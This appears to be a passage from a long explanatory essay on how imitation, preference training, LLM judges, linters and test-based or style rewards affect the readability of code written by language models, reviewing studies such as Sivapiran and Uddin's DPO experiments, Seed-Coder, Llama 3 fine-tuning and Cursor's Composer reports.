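In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) trained five small models on two kinds of data, one meant to make programs correct and the other to improve the five qualities Weyssow's team had used. They started from two versions of each model, a base version that had only been pretrained and an instruction-tuned version that had also been trained to follow requests.

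Each model made its own training data. It wrote exercises based on snippets of public code, then wrote several answers to each. The researchers ran the answers and chose one that passed as the preferred answer and one that failed as the rejected one. For the second kind of data, they changed the prompts to ask for a particular quality, such as readability. A set of 60,000 pairs would have 12,000 for each quality.

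The researchers describe no separate label for readability. Both answers in a readability pair came from a prompt about readability and were ranked by whether they worked. If the model had followed the prompt, both might be equally clear. DPO would then mostly train the model to favor working programs over broken ones, and the preference labels would amount to a test-based reward.

Readability could still improve before DPO, when the researchers fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers alone. By imitating its own preferred answers, a model could learn to write by default the kind of code it had written when asked to be readable. The researchers also tried BoNBoN, which trains a model to imitate the best of several answers and to distinguish it from the worst.

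To measure the result, they used CODAL, a benchmark in which GPT-3.5 scores answers out of 10. CODAL has the same five qualities and the same number of problems as Weyssow's benchmark, so its readability score may well depend on comments too. These are the readability scores for the instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.03 | 4.52 | 6.45 | 6.42 |
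| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8.35 | 8.27 | 8.22 | 8.13 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 7.04 | 7.14 | 7.12 | 7.14 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.15 | 4.14 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Only Llama 3's readability improved noticeably, and it fell sharply during fine-tuning before recovering during DPO. Averaged over the five models, readability was 0.02 points lower after DPO than at the start. The average scores for the other four qualities rose, by amounts ranging from 0.07 points for coding style to 0.33 for explanations, with most of the increase coming from Llama 3.

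Sivapiran and Uddin report more favourable results. In their study, training instruction-tuned models improved the five qualities by 10.6% on average, compared with 4.9% for correctness, and they recommend that teams work on these qualities first. The largest gain they report for a base model is 75%, for CodeLlama, whose average score rose from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10. An average that low implies that the judge still rated nearly all of the model's answers as close to worthless, so the percentage means little.

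CodeLlama's low scores are suspicious. The instruction-tuned version averaged 0.60 across the five qualities, but in Weyssow's study GPT-3.5 had given the same model an average of 5.46 or 6.00, depending on the reference answers. A difference this large more likely comes from the prompt or the format of the answers than from the code. The model's apparent losses after training are therefore no more informative than its gains.

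*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Sivapiran, 2026), the thesis that includes this study, concludes more cautiously that this kind of training doesn't consistently improve every quality in every model. The two researchers also acknowledge that the benchmark's criteria are proxies for code quality and that nobody validated them against developers' own priorities.

Their example of readable code is closer to what most programmers mean by "readable". It shows two functions that find the longest common prefix of several strings. The readable one uses names such as `shortest_string` and puts each step on its own line, while the unreadable one has single-letter names and crowded lines. Neither function has comments. Pairs like this, in which both functions work, would have been a much better source of readability labels than pairs of working and broken programs.

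### The missing experiment with human ratings

None of these experiments trained a model on people's ratings of code. The labels came from two tests in Wen's study, from GPT-3.5 in Weyssow's, and from running the programs in Sivapiran and Uddin's. It is unclear whether anyone has published a study that trains a model on human ratings of code and then measures how readable its programs are.

Such an experiment would be practical on a small scale, because NVIDIA's human comparisons of code are public and Weyssow's team ran its training on a single graphics card. Researchers could train one model on the comparisons as they are and another on the same pairs with the winners assigned at random. Programmers could then compare working programs from the two models, with comments and explanations removed. If they found the first model's code clearer, the human ratings would have taught it something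 about readability.

A negative result would be harder to interpret, because raters may have chosen on clarity in too few of NVIDIA's pairs to affect what the model learned. A large company that kept a copy of a model from just before preference training could get a more useful answer by giving that copy and the preference-trained version the same problems and comparing their code. Comparing Meta's base and instruction-tuned releases of Llama 3 can't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the instruction-tuned model went through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training.

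## What imitation and test-based rewards pay for by comparison

A model that writes readable code may have learned to do so from the examples it imitated, before any ratings affected it. Test-based training can then preserve or erode that habit. To judge what the ratings added, we need to know what imitation and test-based training reward.

### Models copy the tidiness of their examples

Imitation training rewards a model for matching its examples, so a model trained on messy code should write messy code. Researchers often check this by counting code smells, which are signs of poor structure such as overlong functions or duplicated blocks. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) reports a high correlation between smells in generated code and smells in human-written code, and suggests that the training data cause it. Some tasks also lead to tangled code whoever writes it, which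 could explain the correlation instead.

An experiment that changed the training examples is more convincing. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) removed the code smells from CodeSearchNet-Python, a public collection of functions, and fine-tuned three models on the result. The models then produced 59% to 79% fewer smells than before fine-tuning, and 61% to 83% fewer than the same models fine-tuned on the original collection. These figures imply that fine-tuning on the original collection increased smells by about 5% in one model and 22% in the other two.

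So the tidiness of the examples matters a lot, at least for the faults a smell detector can find. A detector that looks for long functions and duplicated blocks would not flag the dense discount function.

### Filtering by stars and comments

Public code varies widely, so teams filter it before pretraining. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested two filters that people might expect to favour well-kept code. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Python, Java and JavaScript, changing only the filter.

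The first filter kept files from projects with at least five GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. It removed more than 60% of the data and made the models worse. The share of programming problems that a model solved in at least one of 100 attempts fell by 3 to 6 percentage points. The share of missing Java lines that the models restored exactly fell from 64% to 54%. The gap appeared early in training, so Ben Allal and colleagues think the smaller amount of data wasn't the only cause.

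The second filter removed files in which comments amounted to less than 1% or more than 80% of the code, counted in characters. This removed 20% of the data and changed the scores little. Results on one benchmark improved by up to 2 points, while results on another sometimes got worse for Java. The team used this filter for its final model and dropped the one based on stars.

If each discount function were its own file, the comment filter would discard the clear version, which has no comments, and keep the dense one, which has a one-line comment. In a real file, the other functions would usually supply enough comments for the clear version to pass the filter, but the example shows that the measure is only loosely tied to readability.

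Ben Allal and colleagues judged both filters by benchmark scores alone. The model trained on starred projects might have written clearer programs, even though fewer of them were correct. A team that chooses its filters this way will keep readable examples only if they also help the model pass tests.

### Language models as judges of training code

*An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes how teams have since moved from filtering training data with simple rules towards scoring it with language models. Some of these scores explicitly include readability. For ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* (2025), a language model rated about 222,000 code files from 0 to 10 based on their readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. ByteDance then trained a smaller model to predict the ratings and used it to remove roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of its GitHub files.

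ByteDance's definition of readable code included consistent names, common formatting and "a reasonable amount of comments". The team also trained a classifier to help select about 130 billion tokens of especially good data for a later stage of pretraining. The examples of what to reject included files that had scored well but lacked comments or docstrings.

When ByteDance filtered its fine-tuning examples, it dropped readability as a criterion and had a model score them "solely on correctness". The team also made about 20,000 preference pairs for DPO by running candidate programs against unit tests. A model trained this way learns to write readable code mostly from pretraining, though some of the fine-tuning prompts were also derived from highly rated GitHub code.

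Removing the worst tenth of the data can't change the mix much. Suppose 30% of the functions in a collection are like the clear discount function and 70% are like the dense one. Even if every discarded function is dense, the share of clear functions rises only to 33%. Much of what these filters remove isn't dense code. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), which reused ByteDance's scoring scheme, reports removing configuration files, data files, auto-generated code and code with minimal logic. Its filter helped more with basic programming tasks than with advanced ones, and the paper suggests that rewriting code for clarity and documentation may achieve more than filtering.

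### Rewriting the examples

In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) directly compared filtering training data with rewriting it. They continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on different versions of a public Python collection and tested each resulting model on HumanEval.

They first scored the files with Pylint, a linter (a program that checks code against a list of rules), and penalized overly wordy comments. Dropping every file that scored below 7 out of 10 removed about a third of them and raised the HumanEval score by more than a point. Next they had Llama 3.3 70B rate the files on ten criteria, including readability, modularity and naming, and dropped those below 6. This added less than a point, which they judged too little to justify the extra computation, so they abandoned this second filter.

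The same Llama model then rewrote the files to follow Google's Python style guide, with descriptive names and modular functions. The score rose by 7 to 9 points. A second rewrite, which made each file self-contained and its algorithm more efficient, added another 5 to 6 points.

Readable examples may make a model better at programming, but a 70-billion-parameter model that rewrites a file can also correct mistakes in it, and the smaller model then learns from the corrections. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

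For readability, how much the examples change matters more than the benchmark gain. Dropping a third of the files could raise the share of clear code in the invented collection from 30% to 46% at most, while rewriting could in principle make every function clear. A model that imitated the rewritten files would probably write in a similar style. Fujii and colleagues tested whether the model's programs worked, so the effect on readability remains a guess.

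### How Meta asked for readable code

Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3 is the clearest documented case of a large company explicitly asking for readable code. Meta's recipe for fine-tuning examples included criteria for judging a program, which the published protocol for its annotators lacked.

For many of these examples, Meta had a model answer each annotator-written prompt, typically 10 to 30 times, and kept the answer its reward model scored highest. For coding prompts, Meta added a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, in which it asked for code that was more readable, better documented, more thorough and more specific.

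In Meta's example, a function counts the ways to climb a staircase. With the system prompt, the model added comments, made the code more readable with more informative names, and saved memory by keeping two running values instead of a whole table. If Meta left the system prompt out of the final training examples, the model would have learned to write this way without being told to.

Meta then had an earlier version of Llama 3 give each answer one point for correct code and one for good style, and kept only the answers with both points. At first this filter lowered the model's benchmark scores, mainly because it removed too many answers to hard prompts.

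Suppose, for example, that half the prompts are hard, and that 80% of answers to easy prompts earn both points but only 20% of answers to hard ones do. Only one in five of the examples left after filtering would then come from a hard prompt. Meta addressed this by revising answers to some of the hardest prompts until they met both criteria. It doesn't report how many of the discarded answers failed on style and how many on correctness.

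Meta also had models write about a million coding dialogues. The prompts included general rules of good programming and told the model to explain its thinking in comments, which Meta found helped produce good solutions. A parser and a linter checked every program for errors and style problems, and unit tests checked what it did. When a program failed, the model got the error messages and tried again. Only dialogues that passed every check went into the fine-tuning data.

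These checks reward readability only as far as a linter can detect it. Some linters would flag the dense discount function because its body is on the same line as `def`. Moving the body to the next line would clear the warning without making the arithmetic easier to follow. The comments may also have had little to do with documentation, since Meta asked for them partly to help the model reason.

Annotators influenced this process, because Meta had trained the reward model on their ratings. But Meta used the reward model to choose among answers already generated with a system prompt that asked for readability, and a separate judge then applied the style criterion. Meta's staff wrote the instructions that explicitly called for readability, and software applied them. If Llama 3 writes clear code, this stage is at least as plausible an explanation as the annotators' taste.

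Other teams have made similar checks. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes how three LLM judges reviewed Mify-Coder's fine-tuning data for completeness, clarity and adherence to coding standards. Such checks aren't universal, since ByteDance chose to score only correctness.

### Fine-tuning and DPO on the same pairs

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares imitation and preference training directly, using the same pairs of programs to train six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning used only the preferred program in each pair, while DPO used both.

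Despite the paper's title, the researchers used software, not human ratings, to choose the preferred program in each pair. They collected human solutions to APPS problems, added solutions by three larger models, and kept the programs that passed the tests. For code smells, they paired a program that Pylint had flagged with one it hadn't. For complexity, they paired the solutions with the highest and lowest cyclomatic complexity, and for conciseness, the longest and the shortest. They assumed that people prefer code that is shorter, less complex and free of the smells Pylint flags.

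They then tested the models on 500 other problems. The table shows the share of working programs that met each standard, averaged over the six models. A program counted as simple if it was less complex than a reference solution from APPS, and as concise if it was shorter.

| Standard | Before training | Fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free of smells | 81% | 93% | 81% | 92% |
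| Simple | 29% | 98% | 56% | 98% |
| Concise | 47% | 93% | 52% | 96% |

Fine-tuning changed the programs far more than DPO did. On average, DPO alone had no effect on code smells. When applied after fine-tuning, DPO made programs somewhat more concise but hardly affected their complexity.

Yin and colleagues explain the difference by what each loss requires. Suppose a model gives the clear function 30% of the time, the dense one 20% and some third program 50%, and the training data contain a single pair, in which the clear function wins. Fine-tuning reaches its lowest possible loss only when the model always gives the clear function. DPO can reach its lowest loss by eliminating the dense function, even if the clear one falls to 20% and the third program rises to 80%. In their training runs, DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected programs.

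The smell pairs may also have been hard to learn from. The researchers matched the programs at random, so two solutions to the same problem could differ in algorithm, length and naming as well as in the smell. With DPO, the model had to learn from many such pairs what the preferred programs had in common, whereas fine-tuning trained it to imitate clean programs.

The size of the gap may not carry over to other settings. A different learning rate or $\beta$ could make DPO more effective. Some of the preferred programs came from larger models, so imitating them taught the small models more than style. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of problems with at least one clean, working program in five attempts rose from 18.0% to 23.6% with fine-tuning and to 23.0% with DPO. The two methods were nearly equal on this measure, which also rises when a model solves more problems.

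A bigger problem is that two of the standards, shorter length and lower cyclomatic complexity, can favour dense code. The dense discount function does better than the clear one on both, so pairs built by these rules would favour it, and fine-tuning would teach the model to write it. The experiment is good evidence that training can change a program's style and that copying selected examples is an effective way to do it, but it gives no evidence about which style people like.

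### What tests leave to earlier training

Rewarding a model only for passing tests does not directly encourage readability, so whether it writes a clear function or a dense one depends on its earlier habits.

Tests can still affect readability indirectly. After Wen's team replaced imitation with a reward from two easy tests, the model's incorrect programs became more tangled. Tests could also make code clearer. In a long task, a coding agent (a model that reads and edits files over many steps) has to return to code it wrote earlier. If clear code helps it avoid later mistakes, rewards based on tests will favor clear code. None of the studies above measured this, and a model that reads dense code easily would gain little from writing clearly.

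Some reward designs exclude style deliberately. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) is about predicting a coding agent's final reward before it finishes its task. One of its prompts has a model write criteria for comparing several continuations of the same attempt, and rules out separate criteria for repeated code, helper functions, formatting, comments or clean-up. This makes sense if the final reward ignores those things, but rewarding a model on such criteria would encourage maintainable code no more than rewarding it for passing tests.

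### Adding style to the reward

Companies can also reward style alongside tests, and Cursor has disclosed the most about doing so. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the reward for its coding agent depends on correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles. Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication. It also watches for unwanted habits and sometimes introduces new rewards to correct them. At one point the model started leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, a habit that a human rater who liked well-commented code might have approved of.

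The effect of a small style reward depends on the rest of the algorithm. Suppose GRPO compares two clear programs and two dense ones. All four pass and get a reward of 1, and the clear ones get a bonus of 0.01. GRPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the clear programs +1 and the dense ones −1. They would get the same values if the clear programs had passed and the dense ones had failed.

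In a group with one clear program, one dense program and one that fails, the values are about +0.72, +0.70 and −1.41, so the bonus hardly matters. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes even a tiny bonus decisive whenever all the programs work. Cursor leaves out this division because it would magnify small differences in behaviour among equally correct attempts. Without it, the clear programs in the first group, where every program works, would get only +0.005. This protects the model from meaningless differences, but a style reward then has to be large enough to affect training without being magnified.

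Style is also harder to reward on long tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that a single reward at the end is a noisy guide to where a style violation occurred. To improve this model's coding style, among other behaviours, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point where the model could have done better. It then trained the model without the hint to match the probabilities it gave with the hint.

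Suppose the model is about to write `>= 100` in the discount function, and the hint tells it to name its constants. The hint makes the model more likely to write `DISCOUNT_THRESHOLD`, and training makes that name more likely without the hint too. This is closer to imitation than to a test-based reward, except that the model imitates how it would write with the hint. Cursor still used passing tests as the reward for at least some of its synthetic tasks, such as restoring a feature that an agent had deleted from a project.

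### OpenAI's statement about codex-1

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) makes the most direct public claim about training a coding model on human taste. OpenAI trained codex-1, a version of its o3 model for software engineering, with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR [pull request] preferences" and to keep running tests until they passed. It called alignment with human coding preferences and standards a primary goal, and reported that codex-1 produced cleaner patches than o3.

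The announcement is evidence that OpenAI considered tests insufficient, but it doesn't show that annotators' ratings taught the model to write readable code, because it doesn't explain how the company measured preferences. The reward could have come from paid reviewers, from records of which pull requests maintainers had accepted, or from an LLM judge with a written list of criteria. Each would reward something different. For example, a maintainer might accept a patch because it is small and fixes an urgent bug, rather than because it is readable.

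"Style" may also have meant consistency with the surrounding project. OpenAI's Embiricos told VentureBeat that the company had trained the model to read code and infer its style, "because code style matters as much as correctness". This training, like Cursor's reward for accepted suggestions, can favour dense code in a project whose code is already dense.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes another reward for behaviour that ordinary tests could miss. A simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model earned a reward if it didn't undo them. This concerns data loss rather than readability, but it shows that a developer can train for a specific habit without asking people to compare answers, if it can describe the habit precisely enough to check.

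### The three signals side by side

The discount example gives a rough comparison of how each signal changes the mix of clear and dense code. Suppose both functions work and a model starts by writing them equally often. The preference rows use the earlier readability weight of 0.3 and assume explanations accompany both functions equally often. The imitation rows assume the model copies its examples closely.

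| Training | Condition | Clear functions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30% of the examples are clear | 30% |
| Imitation | 90% of the examples are clear | 90% |
| Preference training | The reward model learned the weight of 0.3, and β = 1 | 57% |
| Preference training | The same weight, and β = 0.25 | 77% |
| Preference training | The reward model learned to score only explanations | 50% |
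| Test-based reward | Both functions pass | 50% |

Imitation can produce a wider range of readability than ratings or tests can, and it can make code less readable as easily as more readable. Ratings could therefore have rewarded readability more than tests do and still contributed less to it than carefully chosen examples.

None of the three signals captures maintainability, since they don't depend on what happens when someone changes the code later. If the clear discount function is pasted into five files, it still passes every test, looks readable to a rater who sees one copy, and resembles plenty of public code, so none of them would discourage the duplication.

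Some pretraining data include later changes to code. *Seed-Coder* used 74 million commits to train its model to predict, from each commit message, which files a developer had changed and how. But the loss rewards the model for reproducing the change, regardless of how hard the old code was to change. The model can therefore learn how developers repair a badly organised project without learning to organise a new one better.

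A test-based reward could come closer to measuring maintainability if it included a second task. After the model had written the shop's program, a separate agent would add another discount level, and the model's reward would depend on whether the new tests passed and how much code the agent had to change. Five pasted copies would then lower the reward. The dense one-liner might not, because a capable agent can easily work out how the comparison switches the discount on. Such a reward would favour code that is easy for agents to change, but people might still find that code hard to read.
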